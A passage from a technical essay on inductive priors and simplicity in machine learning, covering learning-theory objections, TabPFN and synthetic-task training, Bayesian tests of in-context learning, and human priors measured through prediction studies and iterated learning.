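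Their example is *cross-validation*, which tests several candidates on held-out data and picks the one with the fewest errors. Its opposite picks the one with the most. Averaged over all possible labellings, the two methods do equally well on new inputs. Learning theory still gives a reason to use cross-validation, because it comes close to the best available candidate whatever the problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even with 100 million candidates and only 20,000 held-out examples, the winner's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error, with 99% probability. This guarantee justifies the method only relative to the candidates. If they are all bad, the winner will be bad too, so the user still has to justify the choice of candidates.

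Solomonoff's learner is an attempt to avoid this condition by including every computable hypothesis. This removes the need to choose a set of hypotheses, but their weights still depend on the choice of language, and when data is limited, the weights matter as much as the set.

### The explanatory gap

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by limits on the set of functions a learner chooses from. If the set is not too flexible, then with enough data every function in it has nearly the same error on new data as on the training data. Modern networks don't fit this explanation. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues found that image networks generalise well when trained on real labels, even though the set of functions they can reach is flexible enough to fit random labels almost perfectly.

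Many researchers now offer a different explanation, in which training picks a simple function from among those that fit the data. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that this explanation applies the word "simple" to individual functions, while classical theory applies it to sets of functions. They know of no theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity with generalisation as the classical theorem does for sets. Calling this "simplicity" therefore makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

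An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how little the classical theorem depends on simple members. An unknown function takes the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and the data are $f(4) = 4$, $f(8) = 8$ and $f(11) = 11$. With arithmetic modulo 19, $f(x) = x$ fits the data, but so does

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11).$$

The first function belongs to the set of 361 straight lines, and the second to the set of 361 cubics $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$. The bound for a finite set depends on the number of members, so a learner that fixes either set before seeing the data gets the same guarantee. Yet $f(0)$ is 0 for one function and 9 for the other.

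Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the simplicity of a single function depends on the encoding, since changing the encoding can make a short description long. Counting parameters is no more reliable, because the curves sin($\alpha x$) have only one parameter but can fit any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen points if $\alpha$ is set correctly.

The compression guarantee in the experiment with tables applies to an individual classifier and is tighter when the classifier has a shorter description, so it looks like the missing theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues respond that it is tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen in advance, which is an assumption about the problem.

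Suppose that about a million functions have 20-bit codes, and that one of them fits 1,000 independent, noise-free examples perfectly. Then with 95% confidence its error is below 1.7%. The bound would be the same if someone had given the 20-bit codes to a million bizarre functions instead. A short code matters only because few functions can have one, so it is unlikely that any of them fits by luck. Like the marginal-likelihood bound, then, this guarantee can certify a trained network but can't explain why one of the functions with short codes fitted real data, which is the gap Sterkenburg and colleagues describe.

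### Is the world simple?

One answer is that simple functions do well because the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a version by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, who proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify the principle, but argues that induction has to start from some assumption of this kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that a general claim about the world's simplicity needs strong metaphysical assumptions.

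Simple laws of physics also don't determine which questions people ask, or whether the answers are simple in a network's terms. The laws are the same whether someone asks if a photograph contains a cat or if its number of dark pixels is even. The rule for answering either question has a short description in some language, but the parity result for kernels suggests that a network would have almost no chance of learning to answer the second.

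Sterkenburg and colleagues allow that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but point out that this inference reverses the explanation. The world's simplicity was supposed to explain the success, so the success can't also be the only reason to believe the world is simple. If researchers call whatever networks prefer "simple" and infer from the networks' success that real tasks are simple, they have only restated that the networks succeeded.

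An independent measure of simplicity makes the argument less circular. General-purpose compression programs provide such a measure for the inputs. In the seven-bit experiment, the researchers knew how complex each target was and could change the network's prior. Success on tasks that nobody used to develop the networks would also be stronger evidence than success on well-known benchmarks, since researchers tend to keep the problems and architectures that work together.

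The counting argument in the first section showed that a perfect record on earlier tasks doesn't guarantee success on the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues extend that argument to natural selection. If every possible behaviour is equally common in the starting population, the creatures that survive the first few tests do no better than chance on a new one. They do better only if the right behaviours were already more common in that population, so selection can't be the original source of the bias towards them.

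For this reason Skalse, in his criticism of singular learning theory, treats the match between a network's preferences and real tasks as an assumption about the world that nobody can prove. Goldblum and colleagues are much more optimistic about the match, but they agree that facts about the distribution of real data sets "cannot be proven mathematically".

### Do people make the data simple?

Another possibility is that the simplicity comes from how people collect data. They decide which categories to use, what to photograph and which examples to throw out. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that this process leaves simple patterns in the data without people putting them there by hand, and that a network can find these patterns by trying out a great many. An image network, for example, receives only pixel colours and has to find the useful features itself.

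This account fits image benchmarks well. In Aitchison's explanation of cold posteriors, curators keep a photograph only when several people agree on its label, which removes many of the hard cases. People can also recognise the categories at a glance. The account fits language models less well. Their training text comes largely from the internet, and Sterkenburg and colleagues concede that collecting it involves hardly any construction beyond identifying it as text. People produce language, but not to make it learnable by a network.

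Researchers could test this account by varying the curation while keeping the subject the same. If curation explains most of the networks' advantage, they should lose much of it on photographs with unfiltered labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues offer the idea as a direction for research and don't report such a test.

### Does the preference suit only some tasks?

The third answer is to look for structure specific to each field instead of a general principle. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for images in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the paper argues that natural images have very particular statistics. Relations among groups of pixels carry information that pairs of pixels don't, and some statistics follow power laws, so they change in a regular way with scale. On this account, deep networks succeed because they are good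 at finding and using this structure, which comes from the world that the data records.

This is more specific than the claim that the world is simple, and researchers can check it by measuring images. But image statistics alone can't complete the explanation because, as with the kernels in the previous section, they don't determine the labels. Batterman and Woodward's account therefore also relies on the facts that people usually ask about objects and that objects are largely responsible for the structure.

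In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a preference for simple functions helps across different kinds of task. Earlier work had traced this preference to ReLU units, so they used an algorithm to search for a better activation function for each kind of task. For image classification, the search found activation functions nearly identical to the ReLU and to a common smooth variant of it. For several other tasks, including learning from tables, it found activation functions that give the network a prior with more weight on complex functions, and these networks performed better.

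Goldblum and colleagues found with image networks that, on tables, a preference for simple functions is much better than no preference. Teney and colleagues found that a weaker preference is better still. Both results would follow if the labels in tables are far from random but less simple, in the network's terms, than those of photographs. Image tasks may also differ from one another, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes the role of the preference in different types of image task.

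Of the three answers, this one has the most direct experimental support, because Teney and colleagues changed the prior and measured the effect, but it explains the least. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it something of a retreat, since it replaces a general principle with a list of which preferences work where. The search for a better function also used data from the same kind of task the network was meant to perform, so it could match the prior to tables only because examples of tables were available.

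## Models trained on synthetic tasks, whose prior is built by hand

Teney and colleagues gave a network a better prior for tabular data by searching for a new activation function. A more direct way to set the prior is to write a program that generates prediction problems of the expected kind, then train a network on millions of them. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method and called the result a *prior-data fitted network*. Whoever writes the program chooses the prior, but the prior still has to match real problems, and the network's predictions have to follow from it.

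### From a generator to a Bayesian forecast

Training repeats four steps:

1. A program, the *generator*, draws a task at random, for instance a function from inputs to labels.
2. It draws a data set from that task.
3. The network, a transformer like those behind language models, receives part of the data set with labels and the rest without. It outputs probabilities for the hidden labels.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss on the hidden labels.

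After training, the network's weights stay fixed. To solve a real problem, the user feeds in that problem's whole training set together with the new inputs, and the network outputs its predictions in a single pass. Learning this way from examples in the input is called *in-context learning*.

Suppose the generator imitates the bag of coins from the section on simple learners. It picks either a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads or a fair coin, with equal probability, and tosses it twice. Out of a million such data sets, about 700,000 start with heads, and about 530,000 of those have a second head. After one head, the network therefore minimises its average loss by giving a second head a probability of 530,000/700,000, or 0.757. Bayes's rule gives the same probability. The first head raises the weight of the biased coin from 0.5 to 0.643, and 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757. If only one in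 a thousand of the generator's coins were biased, the best forecast for a second head after one head would be 0.501.

The same holds for any generator, because the training method applies the optimality theorem from the first section. Müller and colleagues show that the training loss equals the average divergence between the network's forecast and the Bayesian forecast that has the generator as its prior, plus a constant that training cannot reduce. The designer needs only a program that can produce samples, and never has to write the prior as a formula or calculate a posterior.

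The average runs over the generator's own data sets, so the theorem guarantees nothing about data that the generator would never produce. The network must also be able to represent the Bayesian forecast, and training must find it. A prior-data fitted network can therefore fail on a real problem because the generator matches the problem poorly, or because the network poorly approximates the Bayesian learner that the generator defines.

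### How good the approximation is

Researchers can measure the second kind of failure if they use a generator whose exact Bayesian forecast they can calculate. Müller and colleagues did this with a Gaussian process. The network's average forecasts and error bars were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its loss was very close to the best possible on data sets of up to 2,000 examples. Training on more synthetic data sets brought the loss closer still. When the Gaussian process had unknown settings, so that the forecast had no exact formula, the network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster.

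*Universal priors* (2026) describes a harder test. The training distribution was an equal mixture of 2, 5 or 10 randomly generated priors, so the exact Bayesian estimator was again easy to compute. Even that estimator made substantial errors on these mixtures, which left the transformer room to differ from it, but the two stayed very close. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (2025), Reuter, Rudner and colleagues trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior over a model's parameters, rather than just forecasts. On real data sets, the samples were similar in quality to those from slower, standard methods.

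These results support the claim that the networks do roughly what the theorem predicts, for fairly simple priors and on data sets like those used in training. They do not show whether anyone can write a generator that resembles the real world.

### What TabPFN assumes about tables

The most ambitious attempt is TabPFN, a network that predicts one column of a table, the target, from the others. The table might have a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained TabPFN on about 100 million synthetic tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025).

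For each table, the generator first picks the number of rows and columns and a level of difficulty. It then draws a random *causal graph*, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop, in which each node depends on the nodes that point to it. Each arrow gets a random rule, which may be a small neural network with random weights, a decision tree, or a procedure that sorts values into categories. For each row, the generator feeds random numbers into the starting nodes and follows the arrows, adding noise at each arrow. Finally, it picks some nodes to serve as columns and one as the target, and makes the table messier by stretching scales, rounding numbers and deleting values.

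These choices encode beliefs about tables. The target can be anywhere in the graph, so the other columns may be its causes (smoking, if the target is a disease) or its effects (symptoms). Some graphs have disconnected pieces, which produce columns that are irrelevant to the target. Many synthetic tables have gaps, so the network learns to handle missing values without a programmed rule. Hollmann and colleagues chose the ranges of all these settings to cover what they expected to find in real tables, relying on their expectations rather than a survey.

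### How it does on real tables

For two decades the strongest methods for tabular data were ensembles such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with them on 29 classification and 28 regression problems, none with more than 10,000 rows or 500 columns. They rescaled the results for each problem so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0.

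| Method | Classification, default | Classification, tuned | Regression, default | Regression, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost | 0.752 | 0.822 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

TabPFN without tuning took 2.8 seconds on an average classification problem and beat every rival that had four hours to tune its settings. The rescaling exaggerates the gaps. If the raw scores on some problem ran from 0.90 to 0.92, a difference of 0.01 would become 0.5. In another of the team's comparisons, which is easier to interpret, TabPFN with half of the training rows was as accurate as CatBoost with all of them, so on these problems the better prior helped about as much as doubling the data.

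Newer versions accept far larger tables. The latest is *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) from Prior Labs, which Hollmann co-founded. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real tables with 500 to 100,000 training rows, it has an Elo rating of 1866, based on how often each method beats the others. Tuned ensembles of LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost models score 1404, 1394 and 1352. On the usual Elo scale, the 462-point lead over LightGBM means winning about 93% of comparisons. Prior Labs reported these ratings itself, and some of the benchmark's maintainers work for the company.

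Results on medical data are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that the previous version, TabPFN-3, beat XGBoost on two small data sets, by 0.842 to 0.828 for diabetes and 0.901 to 0.885 for heart disease, but these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. XGBoost led on two collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU, and these gaps are well outside that variation. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports the finding stated in its title.

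### Where it loses, and why

Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, assembled 142 real data sets to find the weak points of TabPFN and similar models. They did not retrain or tune any of these models for individual data sets. On half of the data sets, at least one of the models clearly beat every traditional method, and on another fifth, at least one matched the best traditional method. Traditional methods won on the remaining 42.

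After Purucker and colleagues accounted for overlaps between the properties of the data sets, only two properties still predicted a loss for the pretrained models. One was having more than 100,000 rows. The other was a *grouped* split, in which the test cases come from a group that is absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The models also did badly when they had to predict the future from the past, when a table had many columns, and when a column had many categories, but such tables tend to be big. More than half of the data sets with a split in time had over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others.

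TabPFN's poor results on grouped data suggest a problem with its prior. Hollmann and colleagues' generator hides the labels of some rows in a table and trains the model to predict them, so the training and test rows come from the same process. It makes some rows resemble one another, but it doesn't simulate testing on a new group, such as patients from a new hospital. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added synthetic tables whose test rows come from a different group, and the new model matches the best traditional methods on grouped data with up to 100,000 rows. This is what one would expect if the old prior was at fault, but other changes could also explain it. The new version has about four times as many parameters and encodes numbers differently. On some of these data sets, Prior Labs also included the column that identifies each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes. Purucker and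 colleagues had already found that an earlier version improved substantially on grouped data without the benchmark's preprocessing, so some of the original gap came from how the data were prepared.

TabPFN's losses on large tables are harder to explain. A good prior becomes less of an advantage as data accumulate, because a moderately wrong prior adds only a fixed amount to the total prediction error. This would allow tree ensembles to catch up with TabPFN but not to overtake it. For them to overtake it, either the generator must give the patterns in large tables far too little weight, or the network must stop computing the right posterior with so many rows. *Universal priors* gives some reason to favour the second explanation. Its theory assumes that, on data sets longer than those in training, a transformer acts as if the likelihood were raised to a power, like the learning rate $\eta$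 in the section on simple learners. A power below 1 would make each additional row count for less than it should. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right, and in Prior Labs' own tests tuned neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on large tables.

### When the real task is outside the generator

Real tables don't come from the generator, so strictly speaking the Bayesian guarantee never applies to them. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Thomas Nagler (2023) worked out what can be proved without it. He treats the trained network as a fixed rule that turns a data set and a new input into a forecast, and asks when the rule's error goes to zero as the data set grows, whatever the true distribution is.

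The error has two parts. The *variance* is how much the forecast would change with a different sample from the same source. It vanishes if each example has less and less influence on the forecast as the sample grows. The *bias* is how far the average forecast is from the truth. Nagler shows that it vanishes only if the rule relies more and more on examples close to the new input. The transformers in these networks guarantee that the variance vanishes, but not that the bias does.

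Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that an input $x$ has label 1 with probability $x$. A rule that averages all the labels forecasts about 0.5 at every input. More data makes its forecast at $x = 0.9$ very stable but does not move it away from 0.5. A rule that averages only the labels of inputs within 0.05 of the new one converges to 0.9 there. A trained transformer is much better than the first rule because it can learn to give nearby examples more weight, and training favours this where the generator's tasks require it. But nothing in its architecture forces it to concentrate that weight on a smaller range of inputs as the data set grows beyond the sizes used in training. On a task unlike the generator's, its accuracy can therefore level off while a tree ensemble, which can divide the inputs more finely when it has more data, keeps improving.

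Nagler's analysis gives a fixed-truth guarantee, in the sense of the first section, which is much weaker than the Bayesian one. It concerns only the limit of unlimited data, so it can't explain why TabPFN does so well on a few hundred rows. For TabPFN to do well there, its generator must resemble real tables in the respects that matter for prediction.

### What a better match is worth

Since the prior is a program, researchers can edit it, retrain the network and measure the difference. In *Shaping the Prior* (2026), using a wider variety of mechanisms, the rules that connect one quantity to another, produced the largest gain of any single change. This change alone closed most of the gap between the weakest generator, TabPFN's, and the best new ones. Adding realistic defects, such as mislabelled rows, extreme values and values missing non-randomly, also helped, and the network did better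 on real data as the defects became more severe.

Each of these networks was trained on only 40,000 synthetic data sets, compared with TabPFN's 100 million, so the ranking of generators might change at full scale. *Shaping the Prior* suggests that a generator with the greatest variety and the most severe defects may be too hard for a network to learn from so few data sets. A broader prior can match the real world better and still give worse predictions, because the network approximates it less well.

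Other teams have made their generators imitate particular features of real tables. Mitra, a rival to TabPFN, mixes causal graphs with ensembles of decision trees, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The generator in *TabAbax* (2026) makes some classes much rarer than others, as they often are in practice, and discards any synthetic table whose columns can't predict the target. Discarding these tables saves training time but also changes the prior. A Bayesian learner with this prior would assign zero probability to a table having no usable pattern, so it would tend to be overconfident on real tables that have none.

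Real tables can also supply the prior directly. In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) trained the finished TabPFN further on 71 real tables from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle. They used a very low learning rate and a penalty for moving far from the original weights, so the network would not forget what it had learned from synthetic data. To keep test data out of the training set, they used only tables with more than 10,000 rows, because all 29 test tables were smaller, and then searched for duplicates by name, shape and content. The average rescaled score on the test tables rose from 0.954 to 0.976.

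That gain is nearly half of the distance to a perfect 1, and it came from training on 71 real tables after 100 million synthetic ones. But the real tables were also longer. Garg and colleagues used up to 20,000 rows at a time, while the original network had trained on tables of about 2,000. The gain grew with the number of rows, so part of it may come from practice on longer tables. Further training on equally long synthetic tables would separate the effect of length from the effect of real data.

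Training on real tables did not always improve the network. It got worse when Garg and colleagues replaced the 71 chosen tables with about 97,000 from web pages, which averaged around 100 rows each and came from a different distribution of tasks than the test. With 658 tables from the software site GitHub, averaging about 1,000 rows, it improved, but by less than with the chosen 71.

Theory suggests that a few dozen tasks can be enough to choose between priors. Jose, Park and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning*, consider a learner that doesn't know which prior its tasks come from and has seen $N$ earlier tasks with $m$ examples each. Its expected excess log loss on a new task, after $m$ examples, is at most

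$$\frac{I(U; \text{earlier data})}{Nm} + \frac{I(W; \text{new data} \mid U)}{m},$$

where $U$ is the unknown prior, $W$ is the new task and $I$ is mutual information. The first term is the cost of not knowing the prior, and the second is the ordinary cost of learning the task. If there are 1,000 candidate priors, the information about $U$ can't exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With 71 earlier tasks of only 100 rows each, the first term is then at most 0.001 nats per prediction.

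Finding the right prior among 1,000 candidates therefore takes little data if it is one of them and the old and new tasks are independent draws from it, as Jose and colleagues assume. Ebtekar and colleagues showed with the counting argument in the first section that some such assumption is unavoidable. The failure of the web tables is an example of what happens when the earlier tasks come from the wrong source.

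### Too few training tasks

A generator usually produces a new task for every training step. If it drew from a fixed list of tasks instead, then by the theorem the best network would be a Bayesian learner whose prior gives zero probability to any task not on the list. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers become such learners.

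Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, with coefficients drawn from a Gaussian distribution and noise added to the labels. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of a task and had to predict the next label. The experimenters drew a list of tasks in advance and varied its length. For any list, the Bayesian prediction is an average of the listed functions, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far. If the list included every possible Gaussian task, the Bayesian prediction would be the same as that of ridge regression.

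The difference matters for tasks that aren't on the list. The learner whose prior includes only the listed tasks has the wrong model for these, so part of its error never goes away, while ridge regression gets as close to the true function as the data allow.

When the list of training tasks was short, the transformers behaved like the learner that knows only that list, and they failed on new tasks. Above a threshold of around 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), they behaved like ridge regression and solved tasks they had not seen in training. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, call these two behaviours task retrieval and task learning.

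Surprisingly, above the threshold the transformer is no longer the Bayesian learner for its training distribution. That distribution is still a finite list of tasks, so a learner whose prior was exactly that list would have a lower training loss. The transformer doesn't reach this minimum, and it does better on new tasks as a result. Something in the architecture or the training method makes the smooth Gaussian solution easier to find than an enormous list of special cases. The designer of a task generator therefore never has complete control over the prior. The training tasks determine much of it, and the network's own inductive bias determines the rest. That bias helped here because the new tasks came from the same Gaussian distribution as the list. The experiment doesn't show whether it would help with tasks from a different distribution.

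### Choosing between simple and complex explanations

A Bayesian learner should prefer a simple hypothesis to a complex one that fits equally well. Deora and colleagues tested this with *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous ones. That number is one in an order-1 chain and three in an order-3 chain. Every order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so a learner could treat every sequence as order 3 without ruling out the true chain.

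They trained a transformer on equal numbers of order-1 and order-3 sequences, with new transition probabilities for each sequence. On a new order-1 sequence, the trained network predicted the next symbol from how often each symbol had followed the latest one. On a new order-3 sequence, it used how often each symbol had followed the latest three. They found the same behaviour with order-2 sequences in place of order-3 ones.

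The marginal likelihood explains this preference. Take a sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol differs from the one before it a quarter of the time. Over 160 predictions, each symbol is the latest one 80 times and a switch follows it 20 times. An order-1 chain has two unknown probabilities to learn. An order-2 chain has four, because it distinguishes the 60 cases in which the latest two symbols are equal from the 20 in which they differ. Suppose a switch follows a quarter of the time in both, so that the extra detail is useless. The best order-2 chain then fits exactly as well as the best order-1 chain. But under a uniform prior, an unknown probability with $k$ switches in $n$ cases contributes a factor of

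$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

to the marginal likelihood. The product of these factors is 13.6 times larger for order 1, which therefore gets 93% of the posterior weight. The more complex model loses because it spreads its prior over many chains that don't fit.

The network therefore needs no built-in bias towards simplicity to behave this way. The preference follows from Bayesian inference when the generator produces simple and complex tasks equally often. If the generator produced order-1 chains only once in a million sequences, a Bayesian learner would make the opposite choice in this example.

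### Do language models have a prior?

Large language models also learn in context, although they are trained on text rather than on data from a hand-written generator. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules on strings of bits, copying the first bit or taking the majority of three others. GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler rule. This matches the behaviour of the small transformers, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 weighs hypotheses by Bayes's rule, because the test used a single kind of puzzle and GPT-4's training data are unknown.

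We can test whether a learner behaves like a Bayesian without knowing its prior. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's current forecast equals the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. The coin learner gives heads a probability of 0.7 before the first toss. A head would raise this to 0.757 and a tail would lower it to 0.567, and the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.757 + 0.3 × 0.567, is 0.7. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. It holds for every prior over coins, so a learner that violates it isn't doing Bayesian inference with any such prior.

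Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived tests from this property and applied them to language models in three experiments. They found violations of the property, and the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The conclusion depends on treating the examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Any model that predicts one word at a time defines a probability for every text, and in that trivial sense it is always Bayesian about texts. But order matters in ordinary writing, and a list of numbers on a web page is rarely a record of independent coin tosses. A language model may therefore be applying a reasonable prior about documents to a problem that needs a prior about coins. For someone forecasting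 tosses, this has the same effect as a wrong prior. Prior-data fitted networks have an advantage because their designers can generate exchangeable data and build the network to ignore the order of the examples.

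## Human priors and attempts to give them to machines

TabPFN's designers based its generator on what they expected of tables. Such expectations are a *human prior* and may differ from the task distribution. A learner can match one without matching the other, so anyone who wants a machine to have "the right prior" has to say which they mean.

Sometimes the correct way to generalise depends on the human prior. Suppose every husky in a set of training photographs stands on snow. A network could learn to recognise either the dogs or the snow, since both rules fit all the photographs. The two rules give different answers for a husky on grass, and the training data isn't enough to determine which answer is correct. The dog rule is correct because people use the word "husky" for a kind of dog. In such a case, a network generalises well if it classifies new examples as people would, which is why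 Skalse wants its prior to match people's expectations.

Other questions have answers that don't depend on what people expect. On these questions, a learner with a human prior will repeat people's mistakes, while a learner whose prior matches the real frequencies will sometimes give answers that people find odd. How often the two priors conflict depends on how accurate people's expectations are, which psychologists can measure in several ways.

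### Predicting a total from one value

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked people to predict a total from a single value. For example, people predicted how long a man would live from his current age, and how much a film would earn in all from its earnings so far.

To work out the Bayesian answer, let $t$ be the value given and $T$ the unknown total. If the question is equally likely to come at any point between the start and the end, the likelihood of $t$ is 1/$T$ when $T$ is at least $t$, and zero otherwise. So

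$$P(T \mid t) \propto \frac{P(T)}{T} \quad \text{for } T \ge t,$$

and the median of this distribution is a sensible prediction.

Film earnings roughly follow a power law, $P(T) \propto T^{-\gamma}$, with many small totals and a few enormous ones. The posterior probability that the total exceeds $T$ is then $(t/T)^{\gamma}$, so the median is $2^{1/\gamma}\,t$. For real films this is about 1.5 times $t$, so the predicted total for a film that has earned 60 million dollars is about 90 million. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. With that prior, we would predict that a man of 60 will live to about 76. If we applied the film rule to people, we would predict that he will die at about 90 and that a six-year-old will die at about nine.

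Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates such questions. They compared the median answer for each value with a Bayesian prediction calculated from real records, such as the earnings of 5,302 films, without adjusting the prediction to fit the answers. The answers were indistinguishable from the predictions for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives. They were also close for the baking times of cakes, which have an irregular distribution that no simple formula describes.

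The students did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. Reigns follow a kind of distribution for which the best prediction adds a fixed number of years to the time served so far. According to the historical records, that number is about 6.5, so a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years should rule for 17.5 in all. The students' predictions had the right form but were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, nearly twice the true figure. Under a prior with that median, the best prediction adds 12.4 years, which fits the original predictions closely.

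The two targets conflict here, because a machine with the students' prior would predict 23.4 years for this pharaoh and agree with the students, but a machine with the historical prior would be more accurate. Forecasting whole reigns from the students' prior instead of the distribution fitted to the records adds about 0.34 nats of loss per pharaoh.

However, these results are group medians, each based on only about 25 to 40 answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, suspect that most of the accuracy comes from pooling the answers. Suppose each person asked about the 60-year-old just recalled one man who had lived past 60 and gave his age at death. The answers would be spread from the sixties to the nineties, but their median would be between 78 and 79, only two years above the Bayesian prediction. A group can therefore seem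 to have an accurate prior even if each member uses a single example. Marcus and Davis (2013) question the broader claim that the human mind performs near-optimal probabilistic inference.

Predictions can also reveal a prior when nobody knows the real frequencies. Experts disagree about how waiting times are distributed, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred a prior from the students' predictions about being on hold to a telephone box office. They had to choose a few possible shapes for the prior in advance. The best fit was a power law under which someone who has waited three minutes should expect to wait four in total.

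### Chains of learners

*Iterated learning* recovers a prior without assuming its shape. One person sees some data and guesses what produced them. The experimenter uses that guess to generate new data for the next person, and the process repeats.

In an example with the two coins from the section on simple learners, one with a 0.9 chance of heads and one fair, everyone gives the biased coin a prior weight of 0.2. Each person sees one toss and names a coin with probability equal to its posterior weight. The experimenter then tosses a coin of the kind they named and shows the result to the next person. If the chain starts with the biased coin, the first person names it with probability 0.284, the second with probability 0.209, and the third with probability 0.201. The effect of the starting coin dies out, and the probability of naming the biased coin settles at its prior weight of 0.2.

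They stay there because, if one person's answer $h$ follows the prior, so does the next person's answer $h'$:

$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d)\sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h').$$

The inner sum is the marginal likelihood of the data $d$, and averaging the posterior over data drawn this way gives the prior. If any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, the distribution of hypotheses in the chain approaches the prior from every starting point. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that the procedure mirrors Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution. Psychologists have also used such chains to model how languages change. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier findings that the influence of the original data disappears over the generations and the prior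 determines which languages survive.

The argument assumes that everyone has the same prior. If half the people instead gave the biased coin a prior weight of 0.8, and the experimenter picked people at random, the chain would settle at 0.49, which is neither group's prior. The argument also assumes that people name hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weights. If they always named the more probable coin, everyone in the original example would say "fair", because the biased coin's posterior weight never exceeds 0.31. The experimenter would then conclude that they gave the biased coin no weight.

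*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied the same method to GPT-4. Each prompt contained data based on the model's previous answer, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The experiments used 100 chains and covered judgements that psychologists study in people, such as estimates of causal strength, proportions and everyday quantities. In principle, the model's priors can therefore be compared directly with people's.

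But the comparison assumes that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference, and the violations that Falck, Wang and Holmes found count against this. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* raises a further problem, that a model may answer deterministically instead of sampling from a posterior. Suppose a model always reports the proportion it has just seen. After seven heads in ten tosses it answers 0.7, and the next prompt shows ten tosses of a coin with that bias. Eventually all ten tosses come out the same, and the chain then stays at 0 or 1. The results would suggest that the model expects extreme proportions, whatever its prior is.

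Another approach is to prompt a model for its prior and then check whether its predictions reflect that prior. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes this check for tasks in which the model should predict with a linear formula. The experimenter collects the model's in-context predictions for many inputs, works out which coefficients would produce them, and compares these coefficients with the elicited prior. If they don't match, agreement between the elicited prior and people's expectations is weak evidence of how the model will predict.

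### A video game without its familiar cues

People's priors cover much more than coins and single quantities. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by removing the cues that let people use it. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but they weren't told the goal or what earned a reward. The researchers then changed how the game looked without changing the layout or the shortest route, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

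| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
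| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

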